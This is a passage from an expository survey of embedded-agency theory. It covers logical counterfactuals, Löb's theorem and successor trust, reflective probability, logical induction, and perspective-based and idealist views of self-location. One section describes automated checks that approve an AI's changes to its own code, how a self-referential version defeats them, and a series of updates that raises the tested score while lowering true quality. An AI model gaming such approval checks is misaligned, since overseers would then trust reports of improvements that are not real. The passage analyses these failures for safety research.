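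Demski doubted that this solved anything, because contradictions could reappear further back, for example if the programmers' notes described A and not B. Taylor answered that the robot should then also expect the programmers to have written something different, and so on back to a difference in the initial conditions, the laws of physics or some random event. She agreed with another reader that many programs could take the place of A. The smallest change would be a program identical to A except that it takes the ten in this one situation. But a troll might count such an exception as a dumb reason, so whether the approach can handle Troll Bridge depends on how the robot chooses the alternative program.

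Demski's main objection concerns a robot that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly. Suppose the robot has learned that going left always yields 10 and going right always yields 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine a world in which its program goes right despite what it has learned. The most plausible such world could be very different from the real one. For example, programs that do this might exist mainly in worlds where going right usually yields 100. The robot would then go right for a reason unrelated to the doors in front of it.

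Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are even stranger, because they require the robot to imagine that a program built to maximize its payoff goes right when left is obviously better. It is easier to imagine that the program has a different goal or isn't a perfect maximizer. If the robot intends to go right on its hundredth turn, it should expect to find that its program is not a pure maximizer.

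Demski thought that this missed the point, and made the objection more precise. He considered a series of programs with built-in exceptions, in which program $N$ goes right whenever at least $N$ turns have passed and it has gone right on at most $1/N$ of them. If a tenth of these programs are in worlds with far higher payoffs than the real one, then probably at least one of the first ten or so is. When the robot has gone left often enough to match that program's history, going right would mean that it *is* that program, so it goes right. Once its share of right turns has risen enough, it returns to going left until the exception applies again. If that program is number 10, the robot can never settle on going left more than about 90 per cent of the time. Demski admitted that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such a robot would reason.

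Taylor replied that each additional exception is also evidence about where the robot came from, since a program with many exceptions probably has a more complicated origin. She expected her approach to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, because both treat an action as a sign of what kind of agent one is. Demski found the idea more plausible after this explanation but still expected it to fail in the repeated case. His objection is strong because the worlds he describes are free of contradiction but give the robot no useful information about its choice. Taylor later wrote that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had thought.

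## An agent that must trust its own reasoning

Suppose it is raining, and a woman in a windowless office doesn't believe it. A colleague who has just come in can truthfully say, "It is raining, and she doesn't believe it." She can't sensibly say, "It is raining, and I don't believe it," even though that would be just as true. The English philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out this oddity, and Ludwig Wittgenstein named it Moore's paradox. The sentence is not a contradiction, and tomorrow she can sensibly say that it was raining and she didn't believe it.

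She runs into trouble if she tries to believe it now. Here $r$ stands for "it is raining" and $Br$ for "I believe that it is raining". If she believes $r\wedge\neg Br$, she believes $r$. If she is aware of her own beliefs, she also believes $Br$, which contradicts $\neg Br$. So she may be unable to adopt a description of herself even if it is true and consistent.

Formal systems have sentences like this too. Gödel constructed a sentence $G$ for which Peano arithmetic (PA) proves $G\leftrightarrow\neg\Box G$, so $G$ is true exactly when PA doesn't prove it. If PA is consistent, "$G$, and PA doesn't prove $G$" is true, but PA can't prove it. If it did, it would also prove $G$. Whenever PA proves a sentence, it can also prove that such a proof exists, so it would prove $\Box G$, which contradicts the second half.

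### The Löbian obstacle

We can prove from outside PA, using stronger assumptions than its own, that it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. The usual argument is that PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers and its rules derive only truths from truths. *Math for AI safety* distinguishes the claim that PA proves $P$, which we make from outside, from $\Box P$, which expresses that claim as a sentence of arithmetic and can be used in PA's own proofs. For PA to prove its own soundness, it would have to prove $\Box P\to P$ for every sentence $P$. By Löb's theorem, it proves $\Box P\to P$ only when it also proves $P$.

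In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an agent that wants to build a successor. Suppose a robot takes an action only if PA proves that nobody will get hurt. An engineer offers to replace it with a faster robot that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. Before it agrees, the old robot has to prove that the new one won't hurt anyone. Let $b$ be the statement that the new robot takes some particular action, and $S$ the statement that nobody gets hurt. The old robot could try to reason as follows:

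1. If the new robot takes the action, it has found a proof that the action is safe: $b\to\Box(b\to S)$.
2. If PA proves that the action is safe, it is safe: $\Box(b\to S)\to(b\to S)$.
3. So if the new robot takes the action, nobody gets hurt: $b\to S$.

Step 1 follows from the new robot's code. The argument fails at step 2, because PA proves that step only for actions it already proves safe. The old robot could look for a separate safety proof for every action the new one might take, but it would then have to do all the new robot's thinking in advance.

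Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use the name "Vingean principle" for the requirement that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do. The same difficulty arises if nobody offers the robot a replacement and it only has to decide whether to leave itself running overnight. The engineer, who accepts the outside argument for PA's soundness, has no trouble with step 2.

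Adding the missing step as an axiom makes the system inconsistent. Suppose we extend PA to a system whose axioms include, for every sentence $P$, "if this system proves $P$, then $P$ is true". The new system then meets the condition of Löb's theorem for every $P$, so it proves every $P$, including the claim that every action is safe.

Many standard logics of knowledge and belief have this flaw, according to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024). In one of them, an axiom states that the reasoner never believes a contradiction, $\neg B\bot$, which is equivalent to $B\bot\to\bot$. The reasoner believes every axiom, including this one. If it can also form sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to belief as it does to proof, and the reasoner believes $\bot$. This contradicts the axiom, so the logic is inconsistent. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use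 such logics to model agents, usually without self-referring sentences. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this inconsistency.

### A series of weaker systems

An agent can safely trust a system weaker than its own. Let $T_0$ be PA, and let $T_1$ be PA with added axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. $T_2$ extends $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. A robot that reasons in $T_3$ can carry out step 2 for a successor that reasons in $T_2$, because the axioms of $T_3$ state that whatever $T_2$ proves is true.

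But every replacement uses up a level. A robot that reasons in $T_2$ can approve only a robot that reasons in $T_1$, which can approve only one that reasons in PA. A robot that starts with $T_{365}$ and counts each night as a replacement will be down to PA after a year, unable to approve leaving itself on for another night. Each robot can also prove less than the one before, although people usually build a successor to get a better reasoner.

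Going up the series doesn't lead to a system that can justify trust in its own reasoning either. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) argues that no AI system can simultaneously be accurate, trusted and as capable a reasoner as a human. It uses tasks in which a program calls the AI system with a question about that program. Developers could train a new version to solve the task that defeated the old one, but they could then write the same kind of task for the new version. These tasks are worst cases, and the system might still solve a vast number of other problems.

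### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

The obstacle concerns proof, and Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász use this to show that a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities a reasoner assigns to that language's sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. A language that did would contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is false.

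Let $P$ be these probabilities, and let $P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$ be the reasoner's own term for the probability of $\varphi$. The reflection principle is that, for all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\quad\Rightarrow\quad P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1.$$

A reasoner that gives rain a probability of 0.7 is then certain that its probability for rain lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7. The principle doesn't make it certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

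A self-referring sentence shows why the principle has to stop there. Let $L$ be equivalent to "my probability for $L$ is below 0.5".

- If $P(L)$ were 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that its probability was below 0.5. It would therefore be certain of $L$, and $P(L)$ would be 1.
- If $P(L)$ were 0.7, it would be certain that its probability was above 0.5, and $P(L)$ would be 0.

The only probability the reasoner can consistently assign to $L$ is exactly 0.5. But $L$ is the claim that this probability is below 0.5, so the reasoner must assign 0.5 to a false claim. If the reasoner knew this probability exactly, it would reject $L$, and the probability would change.

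As a result, the reasoner is certain that its probability for $L$ is within a tenth of 0.5, within a hundredth, and so on, yet it thinks there is an even chance that the probability is below 0.5. Both can hold only if the probability can differ from 0.5 by an amount that is smaller than every ordinary fraction but not zero. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent reasoner of this kind gives all its weight to non-standard models, rather than to the ordinary whole numbers alone. Non-standard models are interpretations of arithmetic with extra numbers larger than every ordinary whole number.

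A more serious problem is that the reasoner can't trust itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent reasoner that obeys the principle must assign probability zero to the statement that it is coherent and obeys a version of the principle. Like the woman in the office, the reasoner can't accept a description that fits it. Demski and colleagues add that the scheme isn't computationally feasible.

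*How to express self-referential probability* takes another approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. Some sentences then don't get a single probability. The theory might establish only that a troublesome sentence has a probability of at least 0 and at most 1. This avoids infinitely small differences but leaves the reasoner without a number to use for those sentences.

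### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that a computer could run in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities every day as a slow theorem prover produces results. For instance, if it has no efficient way to predict the distant digits of $\pi$, it learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to a given distant digit being 7.

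The probabilities are prices in a market. On day $n$, a share in a sentence $\varphi$ costs $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ dollars, and it pays one dollar if $\varphi$ turns out to be true. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its strategy in polynomial time, and it exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor with an algorithm that simulates more and more traders and sets prices they can't exploit.

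The inductor learns to trust PA from experience. Its probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction below a given length approaches 1, even if that length grows from day to day as fast as any computable function. It can learn to trust stronger systems in the same way. Its probability that PA is consistent, with no limit on the length of proofs, settles strictly between 0 and 1. Trust limited by proof length is weaker than the step the robot needed for its successor, but it covers any contradiction the successor could find in a given time.

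The inductor also learns what its own probabilities are. If $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ is between $a$ and $b$ and not too close to either, the inductor is nearly certain of this on day $n$. The required margin and the remaining doubt both shrink to zero over time. The inductor can therefore give some probability to a sentence like Moore's. If its probability for rain is 0.3, it is nearly certain that this probability is below 0.5, so it gives "it is raining, and my probability for rain is below 0.5" a probability of about 0.3. If its probability for rain is 0.9, the same sentence gets a probability near 0.

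### "My probability for this sentence today is below 0.5"

For each day $n$, let $\chi_n$ be a sentence for which PA proves

$$\chi_n\leftrightarrow\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)<0.5.$$

The price on day $n$ determines whether the sentence is true, and anyone with enough computing power can check this afterwards.

Suppose the price is 0.4 on infinitely many days. On each of these days the sentence is true, so a trader who buys a share for 40 cents eventually receives a dollar and gains 60 cents. By waiting for each share to pay before buying the next, the trader makes unlimited profits at limited risk. If the price is instead 0.6 on infinitely many days, the sentence is false on those days, and a trader who sells a share for 60 cents keeps the money. The same reasoning rules out any price that keeps returning to a fixed distance from 0.5, so

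$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)=0.5.$$

Traders cannot exploit the remaining difference, because the size of a trader's order must change continuously with the price. If the price is 0.4999, the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar, but no trader can switch abruptly from buying a full share just below 0.5 to selling one just above it. The orders balance at some price in between. As time passes, traders can react more sharply, and the balancing price gets closer to 0.5.

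On any given day, the price is either slightly below 0.5, which makes the sentence true, or not, which makes it false. No efficient trader can reliably predict which, and the sentence looks about 50 per cent likely to all of them. If we replace 0.5 with 0.8, the price approaches 0.8 and the sentence looks about 80 per cent likely. Unlike the reasoner that Christiano and his co-authors describe, the inductor doesn't need infinitely small differences, because its price is an ordinary number that changes slightly from day to day.

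### Trusting tomorrow's probabilities

An inductor's current price for a sentence also approaches the price it expects, on average, to give later, so it won't price a sentence low today while expecting to price it high later. Suppose it gives a 1 in 4 chance that its price for some sentence next month will be 0.9, and a 3 in 4 chance that it will be 0.1. Its price today should then be about $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.1=0.3$.

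Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem is stronger. Let $f(n)$ be a day later than $n$, and let $p_n$ be a probability. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big)\gtrsim_n p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n(I_n),\qquad I_n=\text{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day $n$, and $\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise. The indicator $I_n$ is 0 if the later price is $p_n$ or less, rises steadily above that, and reaches 1 at $p_n+\delta_n$. The sign $\gtrsim_n$ allows a shortfall that disappears as $n$ grows. If we divide by $\mathbb{E}_n(I_n)$, the theorem says roughly that

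$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi\mid\mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\gtrsim p.$$

Even if an inductor now finds a statement unlikely, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 95 per cent on the assumption that it will later be more than 95 per cent sure the statement is true.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had proposed a similar rule for people in 1984. His reflection principle is

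$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A\mid P_{\text{later}}(A)=x\big)=x.$$

The inductor obeys only an approximate version of van Fraassen's principle, and it would be wrong to obey the exact one. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "on day $f(n)$, my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so its probability given that fact should be 0, but the exact principle requires 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that an agent that knows the exact value of its later probability can do better than its later self, which can't use that value in the same way. The gradual indicator prevents this by giving the present inductor only limited precision about the later probability. If the inductor supposes that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns the sentence a probability of about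 0.5.

Philosophers have mostly objected to van Fraassen's principle for more practical reasons. In David Christensen's 1991 example, someone knows she is about to take a drug that will make her confident she can fly. If she expects to be 90 per cent sure of it tomorrow, the principle requires her to be 90 per cent sure today. William Talbott pointed out in the same year that forgetting also causes trouble. A person who remembers eating spaghetti last night may know that she won't remember it in a year. If she eats spaghetti one night in ten, she will then give a probability of 0.1 to having eaten it that night, but this is no reason to doubt her memory now. Adam Elga's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem also violates the principle, because Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday while knowing that she will give it 1/3 on Monday.

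Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose the woman gives flying a probability close to zero today. A bookmaker who knows about the drug pays her 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she can fly, then sells it back to her tomorrow for 90 cents. She loses 80 cents whether or not she can fly. But the loss shows only that her beliefs on the two days conflict. She would do better to avoid bookmakers tomorrow than to raise her confidence today, which could lead her to jump out of a window.

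The principle is much more plausible for a later self who has learned more, forgotten nothing and reasoned well. Garrabrant and colleagues note that ordinary probability theory already guarantees this kind of trust when beliefs change only in response to new observations. Their theorem extends the guarantee to beliefs that change through further thought.

However, the guarantee covers only the algorithm. $\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}$ is the number that the algorithm produces on a later day, whatever happens to the computer. A robot that will spend the night near radioactive waste can trust $\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}$ and still have good reason to distrust the number in its memory the next morning. It needs an objective description of its own hardware to judge that number. The algorithm also does not make decisions, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it uses its resources inefficiently and that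 its guarantees come with poor bounds on how long they take to apply.

### Trusting tomorrow's choices

An agent may trust its later beliefs completely and still want to change what it will do. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $0.5\times100-0.5\times10=45$ dollars. Once the agent learns that the coin landed heads, paying only loses it 10 dollars, so an agent that updates on what it sees refuses. Its belief about the coin is correct, but before the toss it would have preferred to rewrite its program so that it paid.

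Demski and colleagues accordingly say that one agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't want to modify the other, given the chance. They study updateless agents, which choose by asking what they would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and which therefore pay the predictor. If such an agent picks its whole policy at once, and its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, modifying itself can be no better than behaving as the modified agent would. This is easy to prove, but it hardly involves trust, because the agent has already made all its later decisions.

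They also prove a theorem for an agent that makes one decision at a time. The agent knows that its later choice will follow the same rule, but not which action the rule will select. Under several assumptions, it has no reason to modify itself. One assumption is that it correctly estimates, or overestimates, how good the later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem is also limited to modifications that change a single later choice.

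They would like to replace these assumptions with something like logical induction, but an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They have suggested extra conditions that might solve this problem, but have only conjectured that these would lead to a better theorem.

### Automatic approval of new versions

Developers already use automated checks to decide whether to accept changes that an AI system proposes to its own code. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no such check can approve every improvement and nothing else. Their proof applies to any program that always gives an answer, whether or not it finds proofs or belongs to the system it judges.

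Suppose the present version outputs 0 on a certain input, and any version that outputs 1 counts as better. Someone can write a new version that runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check approves it and 1 if it doesn't. The check is wrong either way, because the new version is no better if approved and is an improvement if rejected. A check that uses random coin tosses can't be right with probability at least 2/3 in every case either.

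The robot that demands a proof of safety will never accept a dangerous successor if PA is sound, but it will reject many good ones. Moser and colleagues show that a check can avoid both mistakes if developers limit the running time of each test and the number of proposals. The program can then test every proposal and return one with a better score, if there is one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar compromise for self-improving systems, requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

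The guarantees then apply only to the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises this score and lowers the true one. For example, each new version might solve one more problem in the test and two fewer outside it. The check would approve every update even though the system kept getting worse.

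## Whether either description is more basic

An engineer can check a robot's reasoning from outside, but the robot has to rely on that reasoning while using it. So far, understanding an agent has taken both standpoints, though one may be more basic than the other. Perhaps the objective description contains everything, including points of view as positions within it, or perhaps agents start with points of view and a shared world comes later. Some philosophers hold that neither description reduces to the other.

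### Points of view as positions in the world

Physicalism is the view that the physical facts fix all the others. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, defines it in terms of supervenience. Facts of one kind supervene on facts of another if the first couldn't have been different without some difference in the second. He borrows David Lewis's example of a picture printed in dots, where a triangle can't be turned into a circle without moving some of the dots. Similarly, a physicalist thinks that the arrangement of matter in a building with three robots settles which sensors detect red and what each robot believes. In a survey that List cites, 51.9 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as physicalists and 32.1 per cent as non-physicalists.

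The history of science gives physicalists some support. Astronomers made progress when they stopped treating the Earth as the centre, and physicists later gave up privileged frames of reference. Physicalists can then describe points of view as relations between things. When robot 2 thinks "the charger is on my left", this is true because the charger is to the left of robot 2. On an influential theory of indexicals, "I am in Munich", spoken by Christian List, expresses the ordinary fact that Christian List is in Munich. A physicalist can therefore deny that Lewis's two gods are missing a fact. On this view, each knows everything about both gods and lacks only a particular way of thinking about one of them.

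This works well for the woman who defies every prediction. Her inability to believe a correct prediction is one more fact about her brain.

Copying is a harder case. A physicalist may conclude that Freya has nothing left to be uncertain about once she knows what each copy will see. Müller describes physicalists who treat "What should I expect to experience next?" like "Are viruses alive?", a question that may have only a vague answer. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help Freya decide how much to pay to avoid the green room.

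### Starting from a perspective

In *Anthropics and Embedded Agency*, the pseudonymous writer dadadarren treats reasoning from a perspective as more fundamental than objective reasoning. His "perspective-based reasoning" takes a perspective to be primitive, like an axiom, so a reasoner can start from it but can't analyse it. He also claims that nobody should mix reasoning from different perspectives, just as nobody should mix theorems from different systems of axioms.

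If "I" and "now" are given from the start, no process has picked them from a group of people or moments. According to dadadarren, self-locating probabilities are therefore meaningless, including the probability that I am this particular person or that today is Monday. This leads him to the double-halfer position on Sleeping Beauty, which Adlam also favours. But Adlam lets Beauty assign any consistent probabilities to which day it is, whereas dadadarren thinks no such probabilities exist.

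He accepts that people with different perspectives can then disagree, and thinks every halfer has to accept this. Suppose a coin lands heads and one copy of Freya wakes in each of two rooms, or it lands tails and a single Freya wakes in one of them at random. Wigner enters a room at random and finds a Freya. He was certain to find one after heads but had only an even chance after tails, so his probability for heads becomes

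$$\frac{\tfrac12\times1}{\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=\frac23.$$

From Freya's perspective, Wigner had an even chance of entering *her* room however the coin landed, so if she is a halfer, her probability stays at 1/2 when he enters. They can tell each other everything they know and still disagree. If she had started at 2/3, as Elga's reasoning about Sleeping Beauty suggests, she and Wigner would have disagreed before they met and agreed afterwards. The halfer position therefore only moves their disagreement from before the meeting to after it.

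Dadadarren recognizes his own position in the dualistic agent, which takes its boundary with the environment as given, doesn't model itself, and keeps to one way of dividing up the world. He thinks researchers shouldn't dismiss this model so easily. If no perspective can analyse itself, an agent that can't analyse itself isn't defective. He compares such an agent to the observer in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and he doesn't expect physics to explain that observer in terms of smaller parts.

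That defence is reasonable for Alexei, but not for the robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. The robot needs to learn that radiation damages a certain computer, which any observer could discover, and that this computer makes the robot's *own* decisions. To stay out of the dangerous rooms, it has to combine these two facts, which the ban on mixing perspectives seems to forbid. Taylor also starts from the agent, but she allows the agent to suspect that it runs on a particular computer.

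### Müller's two postulates

Müller starts without any world at all. His algorithmic idealism has two postulates:

- **Self states.** At any moment you are an abstract pattern, called a self state, which determines everything there is to say about your past and future.
- **State change.** Your current self state $x$ gives way to a new one. The likelihood of each possible successor is what a universal method of induction would predict from $x$.

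A self state doesn't have to be conscious or belong to an agent, and it has no location. If a brain on Earth and a Boltzmann brain both encode $x$, it is a mistake to think that you are one of them but don't know which. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, compare this to thinking that the number five is really the number of fingers on one hand, and wondering which hand. The philosopher Kelvin McQueen co-wrote the paper as an opponent of Müller's view.

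In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits, and each step adds one bit. Suppose a universal computer runs on random input, and let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with $x$. The chance that the next bit is $b$ is

$$P(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

Strings that a short program can produce have a high $M$, so the next bit will probably continue a simple pattern. After $n$ ones in a row, for example, the chance of a zero is usually on the order of $1/n$.

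AIXI uses almost the same mathematics to form beliefs about an environment that exists independently of it. Müller treats the formula as a law of nature that gives the objective chance of what will happen to you, whatever you believe. The exact values depend on the choice of computer, so he counts only claims that hold for every choice as predictions.

The computer may also stop printing after $x$, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability in AIXI's predictions as the probability of death. Müller's formula removes the missing probability by dividing by the total for the two bits, so the bit model has no last self state.

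### How a world appears

Solomonoff's method can learn the probabilities of any computable process that generates its data. Müller proves a kind of converse, which assumes that the bits follow the algorithmic law and that no world generates them. For every computable process $\mu$, with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the chances of your next bit approach those that $\mu$ would give, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates $\mu$. If this happens, your experiences unfold almost exactly as if you were part of that process. Müller takes this to be what having an external world means.

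The theorem favours simple worlds. If one program is 10 bits shorter than another, its guaranteed minimum probability is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as high. Müller uses this to explain why we seem to live in a world with simple laws. However, he notes that the program has to specify both the world and your place in it. The length of a bridge rule, which Kosoy and Appel wanted to avoid counting, therefore matters here too.

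Müller needs a separate argument for other people. Suppose you can predict from the laws of your apparent world that you will see your friend Bob watch the sunrise tomorrow. If you both live in one physical world, it follows trivially that Bob will see the sunrise. In Müller's theory, Bob's experiences depend only on Bob's self state, so Müller has to prove that your prediction agrees with the one based on that state. In the bit model, the two predictions converge as Bob's self state grows, and they are already close if his self state is much more complex than the shortest program for how he changes in your world. Müller argues that the people we normally meet satisfy this condition.

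### Charlie and the pink rabbit

The two predictions can also differ. Müller imagines a computer that simulates a simple world where a woman called Charlie lives. The operator puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house, and the simulated figure reacts with surprise. But the operator hasn't changed Charlie's self state just before the rabbit appears, and the most natural continuation of that state has no rabbit. Müller concludes that Charlie will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit. The figure on the screen now represents what he calls a probabilistic changeling, who is just as conscious as Charlie was and remembers being her.

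The same reasoning applies if the operator switches the computer off. If no information was entering the simulation from outside, Charlie's self state still predicts more of the same world, so she continues to experience it. Müller compares a closed simulation to a movie rather than a zoo, because destroying a movie doesn't hurt its characters.

On this view, the dying patient was right that his question was a real one. He should expect to wake up in some kinds of simulation but not in others. The number of copies doesn't matter, so even if Boltzmann brains or simulated people vastly outnumber ordinary people, Müller predicts that ordinary experiences will probably continue, because they fit the pattern of the past.

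### Objections to algorithmic idealism

McQueen asks what these probabilities are probabilities *of*. Suppose a self is something separate from self states that moves from one to another. There would then be a definite number of selves, which Müller denies. If a relative's self moved into an unlikely state, you would be left talking to a body with no self in it. If a surgeon put the two halves of a patient's brain into two bodies, the patient's self would enter one and leave the other empty, with no way to tell which.

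The alternative is Parfit's view that a self is only a bundle of connected states. But McQueen argues that the connections depend partly on continuity in space and time, which abstract strings don't have. Psychological continuity isn't enough to pick out a single series of states, because a reader's present state has possible successors in which she reads the next sentence, rereads the last one, or throws the pages away.

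Müller replies that he takes "What will happen to me next?" as basic and doesn't need to define "me". Physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. If someone duplicates Alice, and then every copy of her, for $n$ rounds in total, all $2^n$ final copies are conscious, and no fact about the world determines which one she "really" became. Some copies will see unlikely results and reject the theory, but Alice is unlikely to become one of them.

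This last answer assumes the probabilities that McQueen is questioning. In quantum physics, outsiders can repeat an experiment and compare the probabilities with the frequencies they record. Müller concedes that this isn't generally possible for his theory, and that he needs to develop the interpretation further.

McQueen also doubts the result about Boltzmann brains. In Müller's example, an insect walking towards the edge of a table may have signs of the edge in its self state that it hasn't noticed, and these make a fall likely. A Boltzmann brain might likewise contain unnoticed signs of its chaotic surroundings, which would make a chaotic experience likely. Müller answers that the vast majority of Boltzmann brains have almost no correlation with their surroundings. But he accepts that people know only part of their self state, and that he has said too little about how they should use that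 part to make predictions.

Sienicki, in the 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I*, points out that Müller's main theorems concern the bit model, in which a self state keeps its whole history. Sleeping Beauty forgets waking on Monday, and Freya forgets the colour of her room, so the bit model doesn't cover all of either story. Müller is working on a version that allows forgetting. For now, his theory offers a possible kind of answer to Freya's question about what she will see, but it doesn't give her a number she could use.

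### Two standpoints on one world

In 1965, two decades before *The View from Nowhere*, Thomas Nagel described the difficulty of combining the two standpoints, in a passage that List quotes. He wrote that someone could describe the whole world, including Thomas Nagel and everything he thinks and feels, without using words like "I", but the description would still leave out "the fact that I am Thomas Nagel".

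Ismael (2011), in *Précis of The Situated Self*, explains the gap by comparing the mind to a map with a red dot for "you are here". The dot marks a fixed point, where the map coincides with what it represents. Suppose a one-metre plan of a 100-metre corridor lies on the corridor floor, with its left end 30 metres from the corridor's left end. The plan shows the place $x$ metres along the corridor at the point $30+x/100$. One point on the plan lies exactly on the place it shows:

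$$x=30+\frac{x}{100},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{30}{0.99}\approx30.3.$$

Once a robot has found this point and knows which way the plan runs, it can relate everything else on the plan to the corridor. Ismael argues that an agent inside the world it represents always has such points, and uses them in thoughts like "this is what it is like to be here now". She adds that a few points are enough to locate everything only if no symmetry makes the locations ambiguous. A robot that reads N in the world RNN faces such a symmetry, because nothing distinguishes robot 2 from robot 3.

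In her view, each perspective, inner and outer, is "complete by its own standards", and neither reduces to the other. Physicists look for descriptions that stay the same when the perspective changes, so "here" and "now" drop out. But she doesn't conclude that the self is something extra. The "self" in "self-representation" works more like the "self" in "self-supporting", although we are tempted to think that the red dot must stand for an inner object. Her position is compatible with there being only one kind of stuff.

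List argues that some facts about experience are first-personal, that physical facts are third-personal, and that first-personal facts don't supervene on third-personal ones. If he is right, physicalism is false. The same argument counts against standard forms of dualism, because a list of all the minds in the world and their properties is still third-personal.

Centred worlds make the claim about supervenience easy to check. The pairs (RNN, 1) and (RNN, 2) contain the same world, so they agree on every third-personal fact, but "my sensor sees red" is true only at the first. The dispute is therefore about whether there are first-personal *facts*. A physicalist can reply that only our ways of representing facts are first-personal. List thinks this reply leaves out part of what we wanted to explain, which David Chalmers calls "the world as I find it".

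Tim Crane and Robert Howell defend a compromise called subjective physicalism. On this view, some physical facts can't be learned from a textbook, because learning them requires having a certain experience or being in a certain position. According to List, however, the view either keeps the usual third-personal picture of physical facts or gives up much of physicalism.

Supervenience also fails for the robots, which may not feel anything, so its failure alone doesn't reveal anything special about consciousness. List regards first-personal facts as richer than merely indexical ones, such as what year it is now. For the indexical facts, the physicalist reply seems adequate, because we need centred worlds to describe what robot 1 believes but don't need to add anything to the building. The robots can't help to answer the separate question of whether conscious experience involves further facts.

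### The cases compared

In the table, "dissolves" means that people who hold the view can deny there is a further question to answer. The entries are judgements about what each view can offer, because its defenders haven't discussed every case.

| Case | Physicalism | Perspective-based reasoning | Algorithmic idealism | Neither reduces to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which identical robot am I?** | Dissolves | Dissolves | Dissolves | Explains |
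| **What will I see after copying?** | Dissolves | Leaves open | Explains in part | Leaves open |
| **How could an anvil affect my reasoning?** | Explains | Leaves open | Explains in part | Explains |
| **Why can't I accept a correct prediction of my choice?** | Explains | Dissolves | Leaves open | Explains |
| **What if I took the ten dollars?** | Leaves open | Dissolves | Leaves open | Leaves open |
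| **Can I trust my own proofs?** | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |

Perspective-based reasoning avoids the problem of the ten dollars because an agent that never analyses itself won't find a spurious proof about its own program. But the agent has to ignore source code that it could easily read. Algorithmic idealism partly answers the anvil problem, because the apparent world contains brains that anvils can crush. In the bit model, though, another self state always follows the anvil's fall. Algorithmic idealism also doesn't represent actions separately, so it doesn't help a robot compare the two bills.

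Löb's theorem holds whichever view is correct, so a physicalist robot and an idealist robot that both reason in Peano arithmetic would have the same trouble approving a successor.

### What exists and how an agent should reason

McQueen and Müller disagree about what exists, as do List and the physicalists. Elga and Adlam disagree about how an agent should assign probabilities, and the choice between AIXI and joint AIXI depends on whether an agent should learn from its own actions. A view about what exists often leaves open how an agent should reason, and vice versa. Lewis was a materialist but used centred worlds to describe beliefs. Despite its name, infra-Bayesian physicalism is a theory of how an agent should reason, and someone could use it without believing that the physical facts fix all the others. Müller himself thinks it would be "a very bad idea" to use algorithmic probability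 in place of ordinary physics in practice.

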